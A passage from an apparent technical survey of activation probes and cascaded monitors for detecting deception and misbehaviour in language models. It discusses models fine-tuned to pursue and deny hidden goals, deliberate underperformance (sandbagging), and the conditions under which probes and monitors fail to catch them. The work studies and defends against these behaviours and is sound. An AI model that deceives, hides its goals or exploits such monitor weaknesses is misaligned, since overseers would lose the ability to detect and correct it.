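On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of each other, even though the axial probe can have about 300 times as many weights as the linear one. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe did better than the MLP despite having half as many weights, so the number of weights alone does not explain the gain. The gain could come from reading more tokens, combining layers, or the particular nonlinear features. The study has no linear probe that reads all the tokens, so it can't separate these explanations.

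Tuning also explains some of the differences. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings on Qwen3.5-397B and used them for every model. On Kimi K3, the best MLP settings would have raised the MLP's AUROC on validation data from 0.917 to 0.946. The linear probes were still improving at the highest learning rate tried, so they could probably have done better too.

At a 1% false-positive rate, the covariance probe caught the most agent misbehaviour on five of the nine models, the axial probe on two, and the MLP on one. The linear probe caught the most on the remaining model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. So even with about 153,000 training transcripts, the most expressive probe may not be the best one for a given model.

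The gaps were wider on data similar to the training set. On held-out transcripts for Qwen3.5-397B, the axial and covariance probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.997, while the single-layer MLP and linear probes averaged 0.956 and 0.925. Most of that advantage disappeared on the agents. Similarly, the polynomial probe of Oldfield and colleagues gained more on validation prompts than on test prompts.

The added question may explain why reading one token works so well. To answer it, the model has to combine evidence from the whole transcript, in effect doing the pooling itself, and the last token's activation can then hold the result. The wording of the question can therefore matter as much as the probe. In BashArena, a second set of agent tasks, asking specifically about a hidden side task raised the linear probe's AUROC on Kimi K3 by up to 0.12, while the covariance and axial probes scored at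 least 0.97 with every question. However, asking a question requires the monitored model to process extra tokens at every step, whereas an ordinary probe reuses existing activations.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also varied the number of training transcripts from about 3,000 to 152,980. Going from 39,000 to the full set changed the AUROC on SHADE-Arena as follows:

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
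|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.003 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| MLP | +0.006 | +0.175 | +0.005 |
| Covariance | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |
| Axial | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.004 |

With nearly four times as much data, the linear probe gained little and the axial probe gained more on two of the three models, as the bias-variance decomposition would suggest. However, the covariance probe gained less than the linear one on Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra. The MLP's gain of 0.175 on Kimi K3 is so much larger than the rest that unstable training may be partly responsible.

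At 3,000 transcripts, the results varied widely from sample to sample. The axial probe varied most, even when every sample included all 28 kinds of deception in the same proportions and only the individual transcripts differed. A team with 300 labels has only a tenth as many, so the experiment doesn't support training such a probe from scratch on a few hundred examples.

Including more kinds of deception did not make up for having fewer transcripts. With 39,000 transcripts, going from 14 kinds to all 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Variety mattered more with 6,000 transcripts, where using several kinds was usually better than one, with gains of up to about 0.05.

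### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

Instead of making a probe more expressive, a team can send the cases it handles badly to a language model. Such a cascade can use a probe with far too many false alarms to act alone. Its average cost per case is

c_probe + r × c_model

where r is the share of cases that the probe passes on. A linear probe on 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a language model with 4 billion parameters. The total therefore depends almost entirely on r.

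In Anthropic's production system, a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses about 40 times less compute than an earlier classifier that read every exchange, partly because the newer classifier needs less compute to run. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic.

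In this design, an attack with a low probe score never reaches the classifier. If the probe sends 90% of attacks to the classifier and the classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches 85.5%, and a better classifier can't raise that above 90%. A first-stage probe should therefore be judged by the share of attacks it sends on when it forwards, say, 5% of all traffic. Its performance at a false-positive rate of 0.1% matters much less.

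Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. Prompts scoring below the lower one are classified as harmless, prompts scoring above the upper one are classified as harmful, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. To set the thresholds, they start by sending every prompt to Flash, then let the probe classify more and more of the lowest- and highest-scoring prompts, each time taking the step that adds the least error per Flash call saved. The probe alone had a weighted error of 2.64% and Flash alone had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either, although the uncertainty was large. Beyond the best point, sending more prompts to Flash raised the error, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong.

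That can happen because probes and language models tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's worked better than averaging the two classifiers' scores, and it took less compute.

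The rule for choosing which doubtful cases to pass to the language model has to suit live traffic. McKenzie and colleagues passed on the conversations whose scores were closest to the median, which was near the boundary between the classes because half of their test conversations were high-stakes. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, nearly all the answers around the median are ordinary, and passing them on would waste the language model's computation. A monitor for rare behaviour should pass on the answers with the highest scores, or those with scores near a threshold set on real traffic.

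A probe can also outperform a language-model monitor. On the agents based on Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the misbehaviour than a Kimi K3 monitor at the same 1% false-positive rate. The monitor read the agents' actions but not their private reasoning, while the probe read activations that might reflect both.

### Readers that answer questions about activations

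Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced them in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In August 2026, Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce reported scaling them to models with a trillion parameters.

An activation oracle has far more capacity than any of the probes above, but a team doesn't have to train it on their own labels. Its prior comes from earlier training, as TabPFN's does, but an oracle is trained on real activations and has already learned what words like "deceptive" mean.

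Hollinsworth and colleagues tested existing oracles on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B that had been fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The task was to distinguish false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it did not have. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the oracle, 0.91 for the axial probe, and 0.91 for a simple baseline that uses the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" when it is asked whether it answered truthfully. At a 2% false-positive rate, the three methods caught a median of 43%, 40% and 39% of lies, respectively.

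The oracle's lead is small and was measured on eight versions of a single model. But the oracle was general-purpose, while the axial probe was trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts. A team with 300 labels could use all of them to check an oracle's answers and set a threshold. It should also run the Yes-or-No baseline, which needs no training and did almost as well here.

An oracle can also help an auditor interpret a probe's failure. One of the eight models deliberately gave wrong answers to maths questions in English, and the axial probe separated its false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of only 0.63. Evidence from the oracle and other checks suggested that the model did not represent itself as having this goal when asked about it. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. Each question to an oracle requires running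 a language model, so oracles suit investigations like this one, or the second stage of a cascade, better than monitoring every token.

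## Testing a readout on data unlike its training set

Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe and Hollinsworth and colleagues' larger deception probes both lost most of their lead over linear probes when the test data differed from the training data. Linear readouts may be more robust because a simpler function has fewer ways to go wrong, but whether they are depends on why readouts fail.

A readout usually fails under distribution shift for one of two reasons. It may have learned a feature that was correlated with the target in the training data but isn't in the new data. Or the target may move the activations in a different direction on the new data, so the learned direction no longer applies.

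### Learning a feature that only accompanies the target

Suppose a team trains a deception probe on role-play scenarios, where the deceptive answers also sound more like fiction. One coordinate of the activation measures deception, and its mean differs by 1 between the two classes. Another measures fictional tone, and its mean differs by 2. Each has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The earlier formula for Gaussian classes gives these AUROCs for three linear readouts:

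| Readout | Data like the training set | Tone no longer differs | Honest answers sound more like fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, weights 1 and 2 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Tone only | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Deception only | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

As in the earlier Gaussian example, no readout can beat the first one on the training data, so an MLP with plenty of labels would learn the same score and fail in the same way. Cutting the capacity further to a single feature makes the failure worse, because tone separates the training classes better than deception does. The readout that performs well under both shifts has the lowest AUROC on data like the training set, so the team would reject it after ordinary validation. More labels from the same source wouldn't help, since these figures are already calculated for unlimited data.

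Low capacity protects a readout only from unwanted features that it can't represent. For example, if fictional tone depended on a mismatch between two coordinates, an MLP could learn it but a linear probe could not. If the tone had its own direction, a linear probe would pick it up as easily as an MLP.

### When the target's direction moves

Now suppose the probe has learned the right direction for the training data, with class means 2 apart, but deception moves the activations along a different direction in the new data. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the AUROC on the new data is Φ(√2 cos θ), which falls from 0.92 at 0 degrees to 0.76 at 60 degrees and 0.5 at 90 degrees. A more flexible readout has the same problem, because the training data contain no information about the new direction. The obvious remedy is to label some of the new data, as McKenzie and colleagues did.

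### How ReLU networks extrapolate

Linear and neural readouts do behave differently far from their training data. Take the two-layer MLP from earlier,

s = a·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

and move away from some activation x₀ in a fixed direction d, so that x = x₀ + td. The input to each hidden unit is then a straight-line function of t, which crosses zero at most once. Beyond the last crossing, every unit is permanently on or permanently off, and the score is a straight line in t with slope

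Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ·d)

where wᵢ is row i of W and the sum covers the units that remain on. Far from the data, then, the MLP is linear along every ray, but its slope can differ from ray to ray. In the mismatch example, the score ReLU(u − v) + ReLU(v − u) rises with slope 1 as u increases far above v, and also as u decreases far below it. A linear score would rise in one direction and fall in the other.

An MLP's slope can be close to arbitrary in directions that the training data don't cover. With 300 training activations of 4,096 coordinates, at least 3,796 independent directions are at right angles to all of them. L2-regularised logistic regression gives these directions zero weight, since weight there would add to the penalty without improving the fit. An MLP starts with random weights in every direction, and plain gradient descent leaves the weights in these unused directions unchanged unless weight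 decay shrinks them. If a new topic or format moves activations along one of these directions, the MLP's score can change, while the linear score stays the same.

This is a reason to use linear readouts, or strong weight decay in neural ones. It doesn't apply to the fictional-tone example, where the shifted data stay within the range of the training data and the readout has learned the wrong feature.

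### Eight shifted tasks and a test of altered wording

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on shifted versions of eight of their tasks. They changed the language of three phrase-detection tasks. In three tasks about historical figures, they altered how the names were written or used cartoon characters instead. For the other two, on grammar and entailment, they used existing datasets with more extreme examples. L2-regularised logistic regression on the full activations generalised better than a probe on sparse autoencoder latents. This is evidence against the idea that a handful of interpretable features must be more robust than thousands of raw coordinates. They did not include an MLP, so the result is not direct evidence about hidden layers.

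Their follow-up work suggests that the second failure was responsible, where the same concept has a different representation in the new data. They asked a language model to rank eight latents by relevance to each task, then removed the less relevant ones. On two tasks, keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The best latent for detecting the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French, and was not active on the French phrase at all.

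Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, compared linear and neural probes as wording became less familiar. They altered true and false statements by adding typos or punctuation noise, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's, negating them, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to a text's words. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe and a three-layer neural probe both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original statements. As perplexity rose, both scores fell at nearly the same rate, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46.

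However, Haller and colleagues retrained the probes on each altered version of the text, and true and false statements still became harder to separate. Their result therefore doesn't show that an old direction failed to transfer. If the signal has weakened, labelling new data and retraining will not fully restore the probe's performance.

Negation, by contrast, did not reduce the AUROC of the retrained neural probe, although Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that neural truth probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. So the activations still contained the information, and the failure came from the originally trained probe. Retraining on a sample of the new data is a useful test because, if the new probe does well, the activations still contain the information.

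### Medical answers in four styles

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* separates several kinds of shift that most studies mix together. The researchers took 500 exam questions from the MedQA dataset, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, a clinical note and colloquial internet writing. The researchers trained probes for correctness on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 and on two other exam datasets. The results below are for logistic regression, averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

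| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook style | 0.78 |
| Patient's words | 0.73 |
| Colloquial | 0.70 |
| Clinical notes | 0.63 |
| MMLU-medical (another exam dataset) | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA (another exam dataset) | 0.56 |

Testing on medical specialties absent from the training data lowered the AUROC by only 0.03. The drop on MedMCQA was seven times as large, although it also contains medical exam questions. The AUROC stayed at 0.56 when Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions to look like MedQA but left the answers unchanged, so the format of the questions did not cause the drop. Rewriting the answers too raised the AUROC to 0.73. The probe may therefore have partly learned how Sonnet writes correct and incorrect answers, which would be an example of the first failure.

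The figures for the four styles are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer for each style using the test data, which a team with only textbook questions couldn't do. Choosing one layer using only textbook data increased the average drop across the other three styles from 0.095 to 0.160.

An MLP with 128 hidden units averaged 0.037 higher AUROC than logistic regression. The confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style, and the study concludes that the MLP extracts no meaningful additional signal. But with only 100 test questions, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that the two methods perform equally well. The results do show that the MLP did not generalise worse. In a breakdown by style that included some of the training questions in new wording, its gain was largest on clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data.

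The difference-of-means probe also did better than logistic regression on clinical notes, by 0.070 on average, although it was about 0.02 behind on textbook questions. Logistic regression probably did worse on the notes because its L2 penalty was too weak for 800 training examples. The study's explanation, that the penalty tied logistic regression too closely to the textbook style, seems unlikely because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means. A team expecting a large shift could therefore try a much stronger penalty than the one that performs best in validation on familiar data.

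A probe can also keep a reasonable AUROC when the data shifts but be useless at the threshold chosen before the shift. For one of the four models, the best threshold on the probe's probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles.

### Where linear regression failed badly

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, found a case where a linear probe did much worse than neural ones. They trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency, using 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections. For each test, they left one collection out of training. They measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

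Average agreement over all models and probes was 0.587 on essays from familiar collections and 0.379 on unfamiliar ones. A baseline that saw only essay length, sentence length and word length scored 0.336 on the unfamiliar collections, so the activations added very little. The three Qwen3 models have the same design and training data but different sizes, which makes them the cleanest comparison. These are their scores on unfamiliar collections, averaged over layers:

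| Model | Coordinates | Linear regression | Logistic regression | MLP classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 0.401 | 0.363 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2,560 | 0.323 | 0.381 | 0.396 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.406 |

Linear regression was the worst of the five kinds of probe on all four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the best on all three models with under a billion. On the larger models, it often predicted proficiency levels far outside the scale. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that later layers may represent proficiency nonlinearly, but logistic regression, which is also linear, stayed within 0.034 of the MLP classifier on all three Qwen3 models.

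The number of coordinates may explain the failure better. Each probe trained on about 4,700 to 5,800 essays, so 4,096 coordinates would put a regression with little or no penalty close to the variance peak described earlier. That would also explain why linear regression did well on small models. The study's highest score on unfamiliar collections, 0.520, came from linear regression at the best layer of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The failure is therefore better evidence against poorly regularised linear regression than against linear readouts in general.

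### What remains of the case for linear readouts

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training a linear readout on frozen image features with fine-tuning the whole network. Across ten datasets, fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate on familiar data and 7 points less accurate on shifted data. This result doesn't show that a linear probe will transfer better than an MLP probe, because fine-tuning changes the features, while both probes leave the model's weights frozen.

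The same paper found that training the linear readout first and then fine-tuning did better than either method alone. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) later showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining only the last, linear layer on balanced data can often correct an image classifier's reliance on backgrounds. This suggests that the composition of the training data matters more than whether the readout is linear.

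Being linear does not ensure that a language-model probe transfers well to new data. Linear probes lost 0.21 AUROC between two medical exam datasets, and they declined as fast as neural probes when the wording became unfamiliar. These studies also give no support to the claim that neural probes fail on shifted data while linear probes keep working.

A well-regularised linear probe usually performs only slightly worse than an MLP on shifted data. The MLP's average advantage was 0.037 AUROC in the medical study, and Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probe had an even smaller lead on its test set. Some evidence also suggests that a very simple direction, the difference of means, can do better than a closely fitted one when the shift is large, but most of this evidence comes from a single style of writing in one study.

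### Choosing the training contrast

Changing the training data can make a much larger difference. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 linear deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe learned from pairs in which the model's reply was the same factual statement, but the system prompt told the model to be honest in one case and dishonest in the other. They varied the wording of the prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that the probe read. The share of the variance in AUROC that each choice explained was:

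| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens read | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the experiment varied each choice. On Gemma, it covered only three layers, while the prompts ranged from "white lie" to "forgery". All the probes were linear, so the experiment didn't measure how much a hidden layer in the probe would have contributed.

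Natarajan and colleagues trained linear probes directly on part of each of ten evaluation datasets, and the AUROC on the rest was at least 0.993 for nine of them. Training on the standard prompt pair, which contrasts an honest person with a deceptive one, gave an average of 0.689 across the same ten. So a linear readout could separate the classes almost perfectly on nine of the datasets, but training on the standard pair gave it the wrong direction. This is a reason to expect that a hidden layer would contribute little.

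Finding a better contrast in advance is harder. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 0.797, but that choice used the test labels. In a fairer check on newly generated examples of 16 kinds of deception, probes trained for a specific kind detected it better than the standard probe did in 12 of the 16 cases. A team worried about a specific kind of deception should therefore write its training prompts for that kind.

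Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But the two training classes differ only in the system prompt, so a probe could instead learn any other consequence of being told to be dishonest, including the fact that a true reply disobeys the instruction.

### Training examples that break the link

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for exactly this kind of problem. They compared eight existing probes, all linear, which differ mainly in their training data. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. A false answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

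The first test left each answer with the system prompt that had produced it. A probe could pass this test just by recognising the character's prompt. The second test therefore placed the true and false answers after the same character's prompt. A third test set truth against obedience. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank the correct but disobedient "(13)" above the obedient but wrong "[11]". These are the AUROCs of four of the existing probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B:

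| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 true and false replies, same prompts for both | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

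The very low scores in the last column resemble the reversed case in the fictional-tone example. In ordinary training data, honest answers usually also follow instructions, so the probes learned both features. When the two conflicted, instruction-following affected the probes' scores more than honesty did. The probe with by far the most training data did worst on this test.

The new probe, in the last row, is also a logistic regression. The main addition to its training data is a set of questions where the system prompt tells the model to answer incorrectly, with both the right and the wrong answer included as examples. In these examples the true answer is disobedient and less likely, so neither obedience nor likelihood predicts the label across the whole training set. The probe's perfect score on the obedience test is expected because the added examples also separate truth from obedience.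 Its score of 0.976 with shared prompts is better evidence of generalization, since the training data contained none of the characters. On the other two models, its AUROC on the character tests was at least 0.900.

Other unwanted features probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet had an AUROC of only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a prompt. von Klinski and colleagues therefore expect that their own probe could also fail because of features they haven't identified. A team with 300 labels would benefit from using some of them on honest answers that break instructions, sound like fiction or share whatever else its deceptive examples have in common.

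### Restricting the probe to directions that transfer

A team that can't collect such examples can instead limit which directions the probe may use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other datasets. The AUROC was 0.706 on one where a model reports on its own insider trading, and 0.606 on one where a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). The third left little room for improvement.

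They then kept the first 100 principal components of the training activations and searched for a subset that would transfer better. They used labels from the target data to choose the components but fitted the weights only on role-play data. With 13 to 15 components, the AUROC reached about 0.93 on insider trading and 0.83 on sandbagging. The training data therefore contained a direction that transferred, but the ordinary probe missed it. This suggests the first failure, in which the probe learns the wrong feature, more than it suggests that the direction moved.

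A team facing unknown data has no target labels to guide such a search. Yoo and Skapars instead gave a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and prompted it to describe the contrast and rate how well it would generalise. A probe on the 19 components with the top rating had an AUROC of 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse, so the choice of components mattered more than their number. The method needs no extra labels, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and the improvement on sandbagging was small.

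The directions can also come from separate data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. They then reduced each activation in the probe's training data to its positions along the first three components, and trained a logistic regression probe on these three numbers.

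This probe did better than one trained on the raw activations for most pairs of different training and test datasets. It improved most on pairs where the raw probe had transferred poorly. When both sets came from the same source, it sometimes did worse, which is acceptable if the team expects a shift. The training sets had only 84 to 599 examples, so some of the improvement may come from fitting three weights instead of thousands. The method suits a team with few labels because the model can generate as many of the characters' answers as needed, and nobody has to label them individually.

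## Deciding what a probe's accuracy proves

A flexible probe can predict the right label by doing a computation the model never performed. In the mismatch example, an MLP that reads the model's answer u and its stored answer v would score perfectly whether or not the model had compared the two, while a linear probe would succeed only if an earlier layer had made the comparison. This difference matters to an auditor who wants to claim that the model represents its own reply as a lie, but not to a team that wants an alarm.

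### The case for simple probes

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes for image classifiers. The last layer of such a classifier is itself linear, so training pushes the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable. A linear probe on an earlier layer measures how separable the classes are at that point. In ResNet-50, a 2015 image model, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block of layers. Alain and Bengio also warned that a probe able to fit random labels would give meaningless measurements.

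"Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes" argues that probes measure how convenient information is to use. The paper acknowledges that later layers cannot contain more information about an image than the image itself. It illustrates convenience with a photograph of a lion next to an image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person notice the lion in time to escape.

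The argument is weaker for language models, because training requires the last layer to make only the next token linearly readable and doesn't directly require this for deception. The best reason to expect deception to be linearly readable is that later layers also take their input from the residual stream through linear projections.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could be doing by itself. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task works as follows:

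1. Give every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. "Dog" might become a verb and "ran" a preposition.
2. Label every occurrence of a word with its random tag, whatever the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe, with the same settings, on these labels.
4. Test it on new sentences, which mostly contain words from the training set.

The control task assigns each word a random tag. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, this is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0.

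| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. The random-tag result shows that the MLP could have memorised the real tags, though not that it did, so its small advantage on them is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units helped and barely reduced accuracy on real tags, but dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not help.

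On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP was more accurate than a bilinear probe (the closest equivalent of a linear one), at 92.3% against 89.0%. The MLP's selectivity was −0.7. Strong weight decay raised it to 6.2 but lowered accuracy to 90.5%. Hewitt and Liang accept that an MLP may be the better choice for such a task if the researcher also tunes it for selectivity.

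A safety team can't copy the method directly, because if every reply had its own random label, probes could memorise nothing that recurs and would all score 50% on new replies. The random labels must be assigned to something that does recur, such as the scenario. Suppose the 300 labelled replies come from 30 scenarios. By Cover's formula, a plane in 4,096 dimensions can separate 30 points under any labelling, so if the replies from each scenario cluster together, a linear probe will also do very well on the control task. Linear probes were selective on ELMo partly because the vocabulary had far more words than each activation had coordinates. With only a few scenarios, selectivity may not distinguish a linear probe from an MLP.

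### Objections to selectivity

Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. These are Hewitt and Liang's results for the same linear probe on three sets of activations:

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

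The probe's capacity is the same in every row, yet its control accuracy varies by more than 10 points, probably because the word's identity is harder to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang treat this as useful, since it suggests that the probe on layer 2 relies less on recognising individual words. But it also means that selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. If the activations had lost the word's identity, almost any probe that could still do the real task would have high selectivity. Selectivity is therefore easiest to interpret when comparing two probes on the same activations.

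Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the control task. Its ideal solution is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so maximising selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since knowing a language involves a lot of it. They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the MLP mistook names such as "Systems" for plurals more often than the linear probe did. The MLP made fewer errors overall, so they considered it less likely to mislead a researcher.

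### The argument from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues go further and reject the preference for weak probes altogether. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation R and a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to communicate it when only the base rates are known. H(T | R) is the average number still needed once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but every probe gives an upper bound on it. If the probe assigns probability q to the correct label, that label costs −log₂ q bits, and the average cost is

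H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. So H(T) − H_q(T | R) is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound.

Suppose half of all replies are deceptive, so that H(T) is 1 bit. On new replies, a linear probe has a cross-entropy loss of 0.6 bits per label and an MLP has a loss of 0.3. The activations therefore hold at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about deception. The linear probe gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits, which is a less accurate estimate of the same quantity.

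The data-processing inequality then makes the quantity itself look unhelpful. For any function f of a text S,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's activations are a function of its text, so they can't hold more information about the label than the text does. If every text produces different activations, one could in principle recover the text from them, so they hold exactly as much. This would also be true of an untrained network that kept all texts distinct. Mutual information therefore can't show whether a model has worked anything out, and it gives no reason to prefer a weak probe. Pimentel and colleagues consider it a false choice to ask whether the activations encode linguistic structure or the probe has learned the task.

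Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information the language model BERT holds about parts of speech in 11 languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For each estimate, they kept the best of 50 MLPs. In English, the estimate for BERT was 0.16 bits higher than for fastText, out of 3.61. In six of the languages, it was lower. BERT's true value can't be lower, because one can recover the word, and hence its fastText vector, from BERT's activation. The estimates were lower because a probe trained on limited data can't extract all the information that is there. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a rigorous measure of how easy information is to extract.

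### Information that a limited probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed such a measure. One first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average cost of the best predictor in the family, and the usable information is the reduction in cost from seeing X:

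H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Y | X)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information. For example, someone with unlimited computing power can get as much information from an encrypted message as from the original, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message.

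In the mismatch example, if u and v are each +1 or −1 and all four combinations are equally common, together they contain 1 bit of information about whether the reply is a lie. The best logistic probe on u and v gives every reply a 50% probability of being a lie, which is a loss of 1 bit per label, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. If a later layer writes the product u·v along its own direction, the usable information rises to 1 bit while the mutual information stays the same. The auditor wants to detect this difference.

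The definition doesn't specify which family of predictors V to use, so an auditor still has to justify linear probes on other grounds. It also assumes the best predictor in V, which a team with 300 labels won't find. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound grows with the capacity of V, so a small sample gives more reliable estimates for linear probes than for large MLPs.

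### Counting the labels a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction without fixing the family in advance. Imagine that one person has the activations and the labels and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. They agree on a kind of probe and a training procedure, and send the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help. Both people then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its probabilities to encode the next block, where a label costs 0.15 bits if the probe gave it a probability of 90% and 3.3 bits if it gave 10%. The total length of this online code is

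L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, tᵢ is the number sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those.

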